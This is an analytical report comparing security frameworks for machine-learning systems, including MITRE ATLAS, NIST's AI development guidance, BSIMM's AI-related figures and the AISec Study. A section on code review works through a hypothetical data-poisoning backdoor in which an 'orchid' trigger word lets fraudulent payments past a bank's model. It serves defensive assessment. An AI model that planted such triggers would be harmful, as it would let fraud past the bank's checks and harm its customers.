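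McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020), in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, divided a generic system into nine components. Five are things (raw data, datasets, inputs, the model and outputs), and four are processes (assembling the datasets, the learning algorithm, evaluation, and the inference algorithm that runs the trained model). They identified and ranked the risks in each component, 78 in all, and suggested controls. They chose a generic system because they expected its risks to apply to almost any specific one. They also showed how to match the components to a real system, Google's translation model.

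Each risk has a label that gives its component, number and subject. The label "raw:8:looping", for example, refers to the risk that a model's output returns to it as training data. McGraw and colleagues mention a rumour that Google's translator once learned from pages it had translated itself. For "raw:10:metadata", they imagine a model trained to tell dogs from cats using professional photographs of dogs and Facebook pictures of cats. If the training data includes camera information, the model may learn to recognise the type of photograph instead of the animal.

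The ten most serious risks listed by McGraw and colleagues include both deliberate attacks, such as data poisoning, and engineering failures, such as results that nobody can reproduce. They included failures that need no attacker because they think an unreliable system can't be secure. The risks also call for different activities. A firm needs data checks against poisoning, but ordinary network security helps against an attacker who intercepts and changes a model's answers on their way to the user.

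The analysis and BSIMM have opposite strengths. Experts identified the 78 risks by reasoning about a diagram, so the list can include a danger that no firm has dealt with yet. But it doesn't record how often each risk occurs or which controls firms use.

BIML (2024) adapted the analysis to large language models in a second report, which listed 81 risks, again organised by component. McGraw counts 23 of them as risks of "black box" foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other firms build on without seeing inside. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape Risks* (2024) explains that users typically know little about how the supplier collected and cleaned the training data. Suppliers usually examine this data only superficially because there is so much of it.

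This makes some activities impossible for most companies. A bank can check the labels for a fraud model it trains itself, but it can't inspect the text a supplier used to train a language model the bank rents. It can ask the supplier for evidence, test the model's behaviour and write responsibilities into the contract, which Booth and colleagues also suggest. BIML called for regulation of black-box foundation models first and their downstream uses later, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models*.

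### What MITRE ATLAS catalogues

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. Both divide attacks into tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. For example, stealing data is a tactic, and querying a model until it reveals its training data would be a technique. ATLAS also includes mitigations and case studies.

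When MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021, it had taken 14 of the 16 tactics and several of the techniques used in the case studies from ATT&CK, according to the release notes (MITRE, 2021). So attackers' aims had carried over almost completely from conventional systems, and most of the new material was in the methods.

| Version | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
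|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 (June 2021) | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
| 5.0.0 (2025) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.4.0 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |

The figures for version 5.0.0 come from MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) and those for 5.4.0 from LatticeFlow's *MITRE / ATLAS*. The number of techniques nearly tripled, while the number of tactics barely changed. The growth is due partly to new kinds of attack and partly to the number of people looking for them. MITRE credits a project with 16 companies for more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, many of them concerning language models and agents (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026). It now updates the catalogue every month.

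Since 2025, ATLAS has also rated each technique's "maturity", which here means the strength of the evidence that the attack works. A technique rated "feasible" has worked in research. Users can filter the catalogue by this rating to concentrate on attacks with stronger evidence.

ATLAS describes what attackers do, so it can't be used to score what a firm does. In an assessment, it is mainly useful for one activity, collecting attack patterns. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends it for threat modelling, in which a team works out how someone might attack its system before building it. A firm that copied the catalogue in 2021 and never updated its copy would have a list of attack patterns, but without most of the techniques now in ATLAS. An assessor should therefore ask when the firm last updated its list and whether it changed any designs as a result.

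### How NIST adapted its own framework

NIST's general guidance is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of practices that each contain one or more tasks. Booth and colleagues went through version 1.1 task by task, keeping the wording where they could and adding advice on AI. They marked every task they modified or added, which makes their work an unusually open record of what NIST decided carries over.

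Their document contains 48 tasks, of which 42 come from the original framework. Counting the marks gives the following totals.

| Group | Unchanged, nothing added | Unchanged, with notes added | Modified | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the organisation | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Protect the software | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Produce well-secured software | 4 | 11 | 1 | 3 | 19 |
| Respond to vulnerabilities | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
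| Total | 9 | 30 | 3 | 6 | 48 |

The three modified tasks deal with telling suppliers about security requirements, recording where each component of a release came from, and reviewing the software's design. The six new tasks are:

- monitoring how software behaves in the development environment
- protecting training and testing data from unauthorised access and changes
- protecting weights and configuration settings in the same way
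- analysing data for poisoning, bias and tampering before using it
- tracking where data came from, and recording when nobody knows
- including adversarial examples in training and testing.

Of the 42 original tasks, 39 carry over with their wording unchanged, but the work they involve can change a great deal. For example, one unchanged task is for firms to review or analyse their code and record the problems they find. The added advice is to scan every AI model for backdoors, which is much harder than scanning code. Booth and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly.

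The "new" mark can also overstate how new a task is. Protecting weights is a new task, but a firm can do it with encryption, digital signatures and restricted access, which security teams have used for decades. Under the classification above, it is access control and code integrity applied to a new object. Monitoring a development environment isn't specific to AI either. The new tasks that differ most from conventional practice are analyzing training data and using adversarial examples.

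Booth and colleagues rate each task as high, medium or low priority but define no maturity levels, and they describe the document as a starting point, not a checklist. The document does not cover the deployment and operation of AI systems, so a firm that follows all of it will still need other guidance for the last two of Amershi's stages.

NIST published the AI document in July 2024 in response to President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the document remains in force as voluntary guidance. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* web page, last updated in April 2026, lists it as final and still gives version 1.1 as the final version of the general framework. In December 2025 NIST released a draft update to that framework, which it planned to finish by the end of March 2026. The draft adds two practices, one on continuous improvement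 and one on reliable software updates. The AI document has no advice on the seven tasks in those practices.

### A hard case: code review and weights

Many firms require a colleague to review every change to their code before release. Suppose a bank has this rule and applies it to a very simple fraud model. The model uses three facts about a payment, each of which is 1 if true and 0 if false: *a*, the amount is over £1,000; *n*, the payee is new; and *r*, the payment reference contains the word "orchid". The program calculates

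score = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*n* + *w*₃*r*

and blocks the payment if the score is 1 or more. From sound data, the model learns the weights 0.6, 0.6 and 0. A large payment to a new payee scores 1.2, and the bank blocks it.

Now a criminal installs a backdoor by getting some false records into the training data. The records show large payments to new payees, all labelled honest and all with "orchid" in the reference. When the bank retrains the model, the weights become 0.6, 0.6 and −0.9. A large payment to a new payee still scores 1.2, but one with "orchid" in the reference scores only 0.3 and goes through.

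The formula does not change, so a code reviewer would find nothing wrong with it. The bank's rule might not even require a review, because nobody changed the code. Ordinary evaluation could also fail if the bank takes its test payments from the same contaminated records. Some of those payments will contain "orchid" and the label "honest", so letting them through will count as correct. This model has only three weights, so an employee might notice the −0.9 and ask about it, but reading through the billions of weights in a large model would not help.

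Code review is still worth doing in machine learning. A reviewer can find a password left in the training script, a program that downloads data without checking its source, or a mistake that lets test records into the training set. Model files in some formats can run hidden commands when a program opens them, and a reviewer can insist on a safer format. With language models, a reviewer can also read the standing instructions an organisation gives the model in plain English. Booth and colleagues let each organisation decide what counts as human-readable code, so an organisation could include those instructions in its definition.

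But code review doesn't detect the poisoned records, the backdoor they create, any private data the model has memorised, or the replacement of the model file after approval. An assessor who credits the bank for mandatory code review therefore learns something about its code but almost nothing about how the model will handle a payment.

To learn about the model, the assessor would have to observe other things. One way is to choose a model already in use and ask the bank for these records:

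1. the version of the data and code that produced the weights
2. the checks on that data before training, including who approved new or altered labels
3. the results of security tests on these particular weights, with the pass mark the bank set beforehand
4. a hash showing that the model in use is the one that passed
5. the person who approved the release, and the earlier version the bank would restore if it failed.

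The bank would also need to require review and approval for new data or new weights, as it does for new code. In the "orchid" case, the second record is most likely to reveal the attack, because a checker might ask why a group of large payments to new payees all share an odd word. The third would reveal it only if a tester happened to try that word or used a method that searches for such triggers.

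Even a complete set of records can't prove that a model has no backdoor, since testers can try only a small share of possible inputs. The assessor should therefore define the activity as checking the data and testing each new version, and give credit for that. If the bank rents its model, it may be unable to produce the first two records, but it can still run its own tests and repeat them whenever the supplier tells it that the model has changed.

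## What BSIMM records about AI

Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023) listed AI-generated code and machine-learning models among the topics to watch, but none of its 126 activities mentioned them. *BSIMM15*, published in January 2025 and covering 121 organisations, was the first edition with a section on AI. Black Duck wrote at the time that most participants had not yet defined the attack surface AI had created (the points where an attacker might get in) or worked out how to secure it.

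### New and existing activities for AI

BSIMM15 added an activity with AI in mind, "create standards controlling and guiding the adoption of new technologies". A bank with such standards might require a security review before any team connects a language model to customer records. The activity's name doesn't mention AI, so a firm could also earn credit for rules about other new technologies. Like every new BSIMM activity, it started with zero observations.

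Black Duck also recommended five existing activities to firms that want to make their AI more secure. The table shows how many firms were credited with each of them, and with the new activity, in three editions.

| Activity | BSIMM14 (130 firms) | BSIMM15 (121 firms) | BSIMM16 (111 firms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and use attack intelligence | 81 (62%) | 77 (64%) | 78 (70%) |
| Make code review mandatory for all projects | 74 (57%) | 75 (62%) | 74 (67%) |
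| Form a board to approve and maintain secure design patterns | 18 (14%) | 18 (15%) | 16 (14%) |
| Create technology-specific attack patterns | 13 (10%) | 11 (9%) | 9 (8%) |
| Integrate software supply chain risk management | 0 | 1 (1%) | 5 (5%) |
| Create standards for adopting new technologies | – | 0 | 2 (2%) |

An activity's observation rate depends on the size of the pool as well as the number of firms doing it. Mandatory code review was observed at 74 firms in both BSIMM14 and BSIMM16, but its observation rate rose by ten percentage points because the pool shrank by 19 firms.

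Of the five existing activities, technology-specific attack patterns are probably the closest to machine-learning security, since a list of ways to attack language models would be a clear example. They became slightly rarer in each edition, but Black Duck writes that leading firms are already developing them in response to AI. Some may be, but only nine firms have any such patterns, and the count doesn't show how many wrote theirs for AI.

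The new activity has also spread slowly. Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) attributes new standards for technology adoption to AI, though assessors had observed such standards in only two firms. In a separate survey, Black Duck found that 97 per cent of respondents were using AI coding assistants. The tools seem to have arrived well before the standards, though the gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the survey had a different sample and early counts for a new BSIMM activity tend to be too low.

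### The rises in BSIMM16

Black Duck released the sixteenth edition of BSIMM early in 2026, and its website still listed that edition as current in September. In the press release, Black Duck said AI had become the biggest force reshaping security priorities and cited three changes: more teams were using attack intelligence to track AI vulnerabilities, more were ranking risks to decide where AI-generated code was safe to deploy, and more were writing custom rules for automated review tools to catch problems specific to that code.

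| Activity | Rise reported | BSIMM15 (121 firms) | BSIMM16 (111 firms) | Rise calculated from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and use attack intelligence | 10% | 77 (63.6%) | 78 (70.3%) | 10% |
| Use a risk methodology to rank applications | 12% | 55 (45.5%) | 57 (51.4%) | 13% |
| Use custom rules with automated code review tools | 10% | 24 (19.8%) | 29 (26.1%) | 32% |

The percentages in the last column are relative increases in the observation rate. For attack intelligence, the rate rose from 63.6 to 70.3, an increase of 10 per cent. The reported figure for custom rules doesn't match the counts. The rate rose by 32 per cent and the number of firms by 21 per cent, so Black Duck seems to have understated the increase.

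The 10 per cent rise in attack intelligence corresponds to one additional firm. Because the pool shrank from 121 firms to 111, the rate of any activity with an unchanged count rose by 9 per cent (121 ÷ 111 = 1.09). For example, if ten firms without attack intelligence had left the pool and nothing else had changed, the rate would have risen from 63.6 per cent (77 of 121) to 69.4 per cent (77 of 111).

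But the firms that left may have been much like the rest. In that case, about 71 firms in the smaller pool would have had attack intelligence if the rate hadn't changed, and the assessors found 78. The same calculation gives six or seven more firms than expected for each of the other two activities. The totals don't show which firms left, which joined or what the others did at successive assessments, so a reader can't use them to tell real change from turnover.

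Relative rises also make changes in rare activities look larger. Black Duck reports a rise of more than 40 per cent in firms that set standards for their technology stacks, the combinations of languages, libraries and tools their teams build with. That is four times the relative rise in attack intelligence, but the two rises are nearly the same in percentage points. The rate for technology stacks rose 6.9 points, from 16.5 to 23.4 per cent, and the rate for attack intelligence rose 6.6 points. Ranking the forces acting on software security by these relative rises would therefore be a mistake. It would put regulation ahead of AI, because Black Duck credits regulation with rises of between nearly 30 and more than 50 per cent.

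Comparing the three activities with the others in the model is a fairer test. BSIMM has 95 activities outside the Deployment domain, and the average firm's score on them rose from 34.4 to 35.7, or about 4 per cent. Of these activities, 32 had a relative rise of at least 10 per cent, so a rise of that size was not unusual. In percentage points, though, the three that Black Duck attributes to AI had three of the seven largest increases, so they grew more than most, at least among the firms in the pool. It is harder to establish whether AI was the reason.

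### What the assessors counted

Black Duck's descriptions of the three changes are narrower than the activities. A firm earns credit for ranking its applications by risk if, for example, it ranks its payment system above its canteen menu, whether people or AI wrote the code. It earns credit for custom rules if it sets its scanner to flag an outdated in-house password function. Attack intelligence can be about stolen passwords. An assessor may well have heard about AI in the interviews, but the 1 on the scorecard doesn't show that.

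Black Duck's account of risk-ranking and custom rules concerns AI-written code, which is one of the three meanings of "AI security". Attack intelligence could cover attacks on a firm's own models, flaws in AI products its staff use, or criminals' use of AI against conventional software. The new activity on technology adoption comes closest to controlling how staff use AI, though it could also cover a team that builds a model. None of these figures shows how many firms protect the weights or training data of a machine-learning system.

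Black Duck's claim that the BSIMM16 data is "unambiguous" in showing that development with AI requires a new kind of security programme is too strong for the counts to support. They show that some activities became more common while firms were adopting AI, but firms were also facing new regulations and automating more of their work. In BSIMM14, Black Duck attributed the growth of mandatory code review to easier automation. To test whether AI was the cause, the assessors could ask each firm why it took up an activity, or compare firms that rely heavily on AI-written code with similar firms that don't. If custom rules had spread only among the heavy users, that would be good evidence that AI was the cause.

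### The doubling of adversarial tests

Black Duck (2025) listed adversarial tests first in its BSIMM15 highlights, saying that the number of organisations conducting them had doubled in a year. The number of firms credited with the activity rose from three out of 130 to six out of 121. Black Duck also wrote "more than doubled", which is correct for the rate, as it rose from 2.3 to 5.0 per cent.

With so few firms, the percentage can change a lot from one edition to the next. A year earlier, Black Duck had reported a 25 per cent decline in the same activity, a drop from four firms to three in a pool that stayed at 130. Black Duck blamed shrinking security budgets, which had led firms to cut back on slow manual work by experts. When the number rose by three the next year, it attributed the increase to AI.

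Turnover alone could account for the gain. For BSIMM14, 23 firms joined the pool and 23 left. If a similar number joined for BSIMM15 and three of them already ran adversarial tests, the count would have doubled without any firm taking up the practice. Chance could also explain the gain. If nine firms with adversarial tests were distributed at random between pools of 130 and 121, the smaller pool would receive six or more of them about one time in five. This check is rough because many firms belong to both pools, but it shows that a move from three to six is weak evidence that the practice is spreading.

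BSIMM16, the next edition, records adversarial tests at nine of 111 firms, or 8.1 per cent. This second consecutive rise makes a real increase more likely, though the activity remains rare.

Even a real increase may have nothing to do with AI. The activity's full name is "Begin to build and apply adversarial security tests (abuse cases)", and it was already in BSIMM's seventh version, long before Black Duck wrote about AI. An abuse case describes how somebody might misuse a program. For example, a tester at a bank might try to transfer minus £100 to another customer to see whether the program takes £100 from that customer's account. Testing a model with adversarial examples could also count as an abuse case, but a firm can get credit for the activity without having a model.

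Boote (2025), a BSIMM15 author, took the rise as a sign that companies increasingly recognise the need to keep testing their AI models in *Real-World AppSec Priorities Observed in BSIMM15*, but acknowledged that it was not yet possible to attribute the increase definitively to concerns about AI. ReversingLabs, a software security company, suggests in an article that the rise may have occurred because firms found little well-understood guidance on AI and had to look for answers themselves. This is plausible, but ReversingLabs says only that the uncertainty "appears to be contributing" to the rise.

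The same explanation fits poorly with the other increase that Black Duck linked to AI in BSIMM15, a rise of about 30 per cent in firms with a research group that develops new attack methods. The number of these firms went from 20 to 24. The biggest jump came one edition earlier, from nine to 20, and Black Duck attributed it to companies whose products run outside their own data centres and face unusual attacks. In BSIMM16 the number reached 26. AI may have given firms another reason to set up research groups, but the number of groups was already growing and has since grown more slowly.

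### One general model or a separate one

Black Duck has so far kept AI inside the general model. BSIMM16 was the first edition to leave the framework unchanged. IT Security Guru's *AI and Regulation Redefine Application Security, New Global Study Finds* (2026) reports that no activity had shifted enough to be reclassified, and that BSIMM's authors saw this stability as a sign of a mature discipline.

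Keeping AI in the same model lets a firm that took part in 2022 and again in 2026 compare its two scorecards activity by activity, which would be harder if its work on AI had moved to a separate model in between. Many activities also apply to both AI and other software, so a firm assessed under two models would answer many of the same questions twice. Black Duck reports that leading organisations do not treat AI as entirely separate.

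BSIMM previously adapted to companies' move to cloud computing. Its activity for cloud security controls also started with no firms, and by BSIMM15, 87 of 121 firms had it in place. Standards for adopting new technologies could spread similarly, but after one edition only two firms had them, compared with nine for the cloud activity at the same stage.

A general maturity model can hide the practices that matter most for machine learning. For example, two banks might both train fraud-detection models. One studies reports of data poisoning and has its researchers try to plant backdoors in its own model. The other studies reports of stolen passwords and has its researchers attack the login page. Both would get credit for attack intelligence and for a research group, although only the first has done anything specific to its model. The first bank would get no extra credit for checking every new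 training label, because none of BSIMM's 128 activities mentions training data.

Caroline Wong, chief strategy officer at Axari, told ReversingLabs that security teams must be ready to ask where code came from, how prompts are handled, whether training data is exposed and whether existing controls are adequate. She also values BSIMM as a record of what organisations actually do. But a team could answer few of her questions about AI from a BSIMM scorecard.

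The small number of new activities is weaker evidence for a single maturity model than it looks. BSIMM's assessors find new activities through interviews, and they may not interview the data scientists who look after a firm's machine-learning models. A practice that only those data scientists carry out could therefore stay off the list for years. The small number might mean that firms secure AI with the activities they already had, or that the assessors have not yet spoken to the people doing something different.

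A single data pool also makes it hard to choose the right denominator for observation rates. Suppose 30 of the 111 firms train their own models and 15 of those check their training data for poisoning. The observation rate would be 14 per cent for the whole pool but 50 per cent among the firms that need the activity. A bank that trains a fraud model would want the second figure. The first would make a practice that is common among such firms look rare, and BSIMM might place it at level 3.

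The BSIMM team could address much of this by keeping the existing activities, noting which observations covered a machine-learning system, and adding a few activities such as checks on training data. Old scorecards would remain comparable, and firms that build models could see results from similar firms. However, assessments would take longer, and some groups of firms might be too small to keep anonymous. A separate model such as the AISec Study, which counts 64 AI security activities, can go into much more detail, but it has to collect its own data before its comparisons mean much.

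## The AISec Study: a BSIMM-style count of AI security activities

The AISec Study uses interviews, as BSIMM does, but covers only AI. UltraViolet Cyber, an American security services company, published it in 2026. Its interviewers spoke confidentially to leaders in security, AI, governance and engineering at ten organisations, and scored each organisation against the same catalogue of 64 activities. The organisations came from banking, enterprise software, healthcare, manufacturing, hospitality, government and the nonprofit sector.

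UltraViolet groups the activities into three domains: Direction & Oversight, Engineering & Usage, and Assurance & Protection. It also divides them into ten capabilities, which correspond to BSIMM's practices. The capabilities are Strategy, Visibility, Governance & Policy, Model Lifecycle, AI SDLC (software development life cycle), AI SecOps (security operations), Data Governance, Security Assurance, Runtime Monitoring, and Incident Response.

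The choice of interviewees fills a gap in BSIMM, whose assessors may never meet the people who train a firm's models. But leaders often know the rules better than how closely each team follows them. A head of AI may believe that every model passed a security test before release, even though an engineer knows of one that skipped it.

### Breadth, depth and the two widest gaps

UltraViolet uses "breadth" to mean the number of activities an organisation has at least started, and "depth" to mean how consistently it carries them out. For example, a hospital that forbids staff to paste patient records into chatbots has started an activity. To do it in depth, the hospital might also need software that blocks such records and someone to follow up the alerts.

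The study reports a gap between breadth and depth. UltraViolet Cyber's *See Where Your AI Security Program Actually Stands*, which advertises an assessment based on the same catalogue, also describes this gap. It says most security teams have an AI policy, an approval procedure and a governance board, but fewer can show which controls they enforce once code is in use and agents are acting on their own. It doesn't give figures for either group.

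UltraViolet Cyber found the widest gaps between adoption and control in coding assistants and agent identity. Controls on coding assistants could include a list of permitted tools, limits on the code those tools can read, and human review of what they write. Agent identity concerns which account an AI agent acts under. Suppose an agent at a bank issues refunds through the login of the employee who set it up. The agent has all her permissions, including ones it doesn't need, and the bank can't tell its refunds from hers in the logs. Giving the agent its own account, limited to refunds under £50, would solve both problems.

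UltraViolet Cyber has a commercial interest in these findings. Besides the assessment, it sells threat modelling, testing, monitoring and training for AI, and readers who learn that AI security programmes lack depth have a reason to buy these services. The findings are still plausible, and surveys by other organisations also suggest that companies adopt AI tools faster than they introduce controls for them.

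### The activity list and the link with Black Duck

UltraViolet's website names the ten capabilities but does not list the 64 activities. BSIMM describes every activity publicly, so a reader can check how much a firm must do to earn credit. A reader of the AISec website can't tell, for example, whether an organisation can satisfy an activity on coding assistants by writing a policy or has to block unapproved tools.

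The website also doesn't explain how UltraViolet drew up the catalogue. BSIMM's founders drew theirs from interviews. UltraViolet credits BSIMM's interview method as its inspiration, but it could have written its list before the interviews, from published guidance and its own experience. The catalogue would then be partly prescriptive, because it would list activities UltraViolet expected to find, whether or not any organisation did them. If the results show that none of the ten organisations carried out some of the activities, UltraViolet can't have taken the whole list from what they did.

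In September 2025, before the study, UltraViolet Cyber announced that it had bought Black Duck's application security testing services, which included penetration testing, threat modelling, architecture risk analysis and advice on secure software development. Black Duck was the Software Integrity Group of Synopsys until Synopsys spun it off in 2024, according to Security Boulevard's *UltraViolet Cyber Acquires Application Security Testing Service from Black Duck* (2025). Black Duck kept its software products and agreed to work with UltraViolet commercially.

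BSIMM stayed with Black Duck. UltraViolet did not mention BSIMM in its announcement, and Black Duck released the sixteenth edition five months after the sale. The AISec Study is therefore neither an edition of BSIMM nor its official successor.

Staff seem to have moved as well. UltraViolet would have to absorb Black Duck's testing team without losing the quality of its work, according to Security Buzz's *UltraViolet Makes a Bet on Unified Offense-Defense for the AI Code Era*. Some of that team may have worked on BSIMM, because Synopsys had offered BSIMM alongside penetration testing and threat modelling, and at least one consultant did all three, according to Black Duck's *Ashutosh Agrawal*. This is only circumstantial evidence that BSIMM assessors joined UltraViolet, and it is not evidence that they designed the AISec catalogue.

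Drew Kilbourne, one of UltraViolet's leaders, spent 12 years at Cigital, the consultancy where BSIMM began, according to his UltraViolet Cyber profile. Synopsys later bought Cigital, and SecuritySenses lists Kilbourne as Synopsys' managing director of security consulting for North America in 2021. His profile does not mention whether he came to UltraViolet through the sale or had any part in the study. The study's named commentator is Aravind Venkataraman, UltraViolet's vice-president of technology.

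Security Buzz also raised a concern about independence, because UltraViolet's testers need to be free to report flaws in systems that the company's own tools protect. The same concern applies to its AI assessments. If UltraViolet supplies a client's monitoring, an assessor who rates that client low for Runtime Monitoring is criticising a colleague's work.

### How the coverage score works

BSIMM's assessors give each activity a 1 or a blank. UltraViolet Cyber uses three ratings instead: Established counts as 1, Emerging as 0.5 and Unobserved as 0. The intermediate rating is meant to distinguish a pilot from a control that an organisation can repeat reliably. The coverage score is the total as a share of the 64 activities:

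coverage score = (established + 0.5 × emerging) ÷ 64.

UltraViolet illustrates the calculation with a made-up organisation that has 13 established activities, 36 emerging and 15 unobserved. The established activities contribute 13 points and the emerging ones 18, for a total of 31 out of 64, or 48 per cent. The organisation's breadth is 77 per cent, because it has started 49 of the 64 activities. The sample also shows a pool average and a top score, but UltraViolet labels all these figures as illustrative, so they are not results from the ten organisations.

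Very different organisations can get the same score. The table compares UltraViolet's sample with two other invented organisations.

| Organisation | Established | Emerging | Unobserved | Coverage score | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraViolet's sample | 13 | 36 | 15 | 31/64 (48%) | 49/64 (77%) |
| Few activities, all established | 31 | 0 | 33 | 31/64 (48%) | 31/64 (48%) |
| Nearly everything at the pilot stage | 0 | 62 | 2 | 31/64 (48%) | 62/64 (97%) |

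The organisation with 31 established activities has reliable controls in about half the catalogue and nothing in the rest. Its managers need to find out whether any of the 33 missing activities leaves it open to a serious attack. The organisation with 62 pilots has tried almost every activity but can't depend on any of them. Both score 48 per cent, so a board that saw only the score would not know which problem it had.

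The tie between these organisations also depends on counting each emerging activity as one half. The organisation with 31 established activities would score 48 per cent at any weight. At a weight of 0.25, UltraViolet's sample would fall to 34 per cent and the organisation with 62 pilots to 24 per cent. At 0.75, the organisation with 62 pilots would lead with 73 per cent, and the sample would score 62.5 per cent. One half is a simple weight, but UltraViolet offers no evidence that a pilot gives half the protection of an established control. Some pilots give almost none. For example, if a bank monitors only one of its 20 agents, an attacker can use any of the other 19.

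The weighting gives an organisation as much credit for starting a pilot as for turning one into an established control. The sample organisation could add 7.5 points, raising its score from 48 to 60 per cent, either by starting pilots for all 15 unobserved activities or by turning 15 of its 36 pilots into established controls. Starting pilots is probably easier, so a manager with a target to meet might choose that even if the organisation already had more pilots than it could finish.

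The score counts every activity equally, as BSIMM's does. Keeping an attacker from copying a model's weights adds no more to the score than a minor piece of record-keeping, if the catalogue includes both. UltraViolet's private reports partly offset this by showing the rating for each activity and ranking recommendations by the size of the gap they would close, although the largest gap may not be the most dangerous.

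The sample results also separate ten "table-stakes" controls, which UltraViolet apparently regards as basic, from 13 "frontier" activities. The made-up organisation has all ten basic controls and has begun seven frontier activities. This breakdown is more informative than the total, though UltraViolet doesn't explain how it assigned activities to the two groups. UltraViolet also places scores on a scale of Early, Developing, Established and Leading, without giving the cut-offs. Readers could easily be confused by "Established", which can describe either one activity or an organisation's overall score.

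### What ten organisations can show

Suppose UltraViolet's interviewers observed an activity at five of the ten organisations. The observation rate is exactly 50 per cent for those ten, but it is a very uncertain estimate of the rate among organisations in general, because the interviewers might easily have observed the activity at three or seven of another ten.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated so that about 95 out of 100 random samples would produce one containing the true rate. The Wilson interval is a version that works well for small samples. When half of *n* organisations carry out an activity, it is

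0.5 ± 1.96 ÷ (2√(*n* + 1.96²)).

For ten organisations, the interval is 0.5 ± 0.26, or about 24 to 76 per cent. For the 111 organisations in BSIMM's sixteenth edition, it is 0.5 ± 0.09, or about 41 to 59 per cent. The other intervals below come from the general formula.

| Organisations with the activity | Observation rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
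| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| About half of 111 | 50% | 41% to 59% |

A sample of ten organisations can be enough to show a large gap. If nine of the ten let programmers use coding assistants and only two controlled the assistants well, the intervals would be 60 to 98 per cent and 6 to 51 per cent. These do not overlap, so if the sample were random, it would be fairly strong evidence that more organisations in the wider population allow assistants than control them well.

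Ranking the gaps is much harder. Suppose agent identity also had nine adopters and two organisations with good controls, while customer chatbots had nine and three. The gaps would then differ by only one organisation, and a different sample of ten could reverse their order. UltraViolet's finding that coding assistants and agent identity have gaps is therefore better supported than its finding that these gaps are the widest.

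The intervals also assume random sampling, and neither pool is a random sample. BSIMM's firms have a software security group and are willing to pay for an assessment. UltraViolet doesn't explain how it recruited its ten organisations, but organisations that let outsiders question their leaders about AI security may take the subject more seriously than most. Adding organisations of the same kind would narrow the intervals without correcting the bias.

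The AISec pool is too small for comparisons by sector. If each organisation belongs to one of the seven sectors, at least four sectors have only one organisation and none has more than four. A hospital that bought the assessment might have only one other healthcare organisation to compare itself with, and publishing a healthcare average could reveal that organisation's score. The smallest industry group for which BSIMM published results in 2022 had 11 firms, more than the whole AISec pool.

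The study also charts the average, lowest and highest scores for each capability. A single organisation can set the lowest or highest score. The average is steadier, but if an organisation scoring 90 per cent replaced one scoring 30 per cent, the average would rise by six points without any organisation improving.

BSIMM itself began with only nine firms, so a model with a small first pool can still be useful. But BSIMM's early rates, such as 100 per cent for awareness training, were a poor guide to other firms.

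### How the method differs from BSIMM's

| | BSIMM, sixteenth edition | AISec Study |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An organisation's software security initiative | How an organisation governs, builds and defends AI |
| Organisations | 111 | 10 |
| Activities | 128, with public descriptions | 64, not listed on the study's website |
| Groups | 12 practices in four domains | Ten capabilities in three domains |
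| Origin of the list | Interviews with nine firms, with later additions | Not explained on the website |
| Interviewees | The software security group and people elsewhere in the firm | Leaders in security, AI, governance and engineering |
| Rating of an activity | 1 or blank | 1, 0.5 or 0 |
| Rank of an activity | Three levels, based mainly on how many firms do it | "Table-stakes" and "frontier" groups, basis not explained |
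| Results over time | Sixteen editions since 2009 | One study |

The half mark is an improvement for a subject as new as AI security, in which many organisations are still running pilots. Under BSIMM's rule, UltraViolet's sample organisation could score anywhere from 13 to 49 out of 64, depending on how many of its 36 emerging activities the assessor thought deserved credit. Under the AISec method, the assessor records these activities as unfinished.

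But an assessor must now judge two boundaries instead of one, between Unobserved and Emerging and between Emerging and Established. If one assessor rated eight activities as Established and a stricter colleague rated the same eight as Emerging, their scores for the organisation would differ by 4/64, or about six percentage points. UltraViolet could measure this disagreement by having two assessors rate the same interviews independently and publishing how often they agreed.

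In the assessment as UltraViolet Cyber describes it, the assessors choose interviewees with the client, interview them, score the answers, compare the score with the pool and deliver a private report. None of these steps requires the assessors to inspect a document or test a system, so the company's advertised claim that it measures what teams do, "not what they claim", is too strong. Interviews do have advantages over a questionnaire, since an assessor can ask for an example or notice that two people disagree. If the head of security believes that every agent has its own account and the head of engineering mentions a shared one, the assessor learns something a survey would probably have missed. But the assessor might need to see the list of accounts to discover that both are mistaken.

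BSIMM also depends heavily on interviews, though Synopsys told firms that score themselves to collect records of an activity before counting it. The AISec assessment would benefit from the same rule, especially for the Established rating.

### Building models and using AI products

The catalogue covers both machine-learning systems that organisations build and AI products they use, but nobody can calculate the share devoted to each without the list of 64 activities. The capability names give only a rough idea, because nearly all of them could apply to either. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

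| Capability | Possible activity when building a model | Possible activity when using an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Decide which models to train in-house | Decide which tasks to give to AI |
| Visibility | Keep a list of trained models | Find out which chatbots staff use |
| Governance & Policy | Approve a model for release | Approve a product for purchase |
| Model Lifecycle | Record the data behind each version | Retest when a supplier changes its model |
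| AI SDLC | Review the training code | Review AI-written code |
| AI SecOps | Defend the training servers | Use AI to sort security alerts |
| Data Governance | Check training data for poisoning | Keep customer records out of chatbots |
| Security Assurance | Test a model with adversarial examples | Test a rented chatbot for prompt injection |
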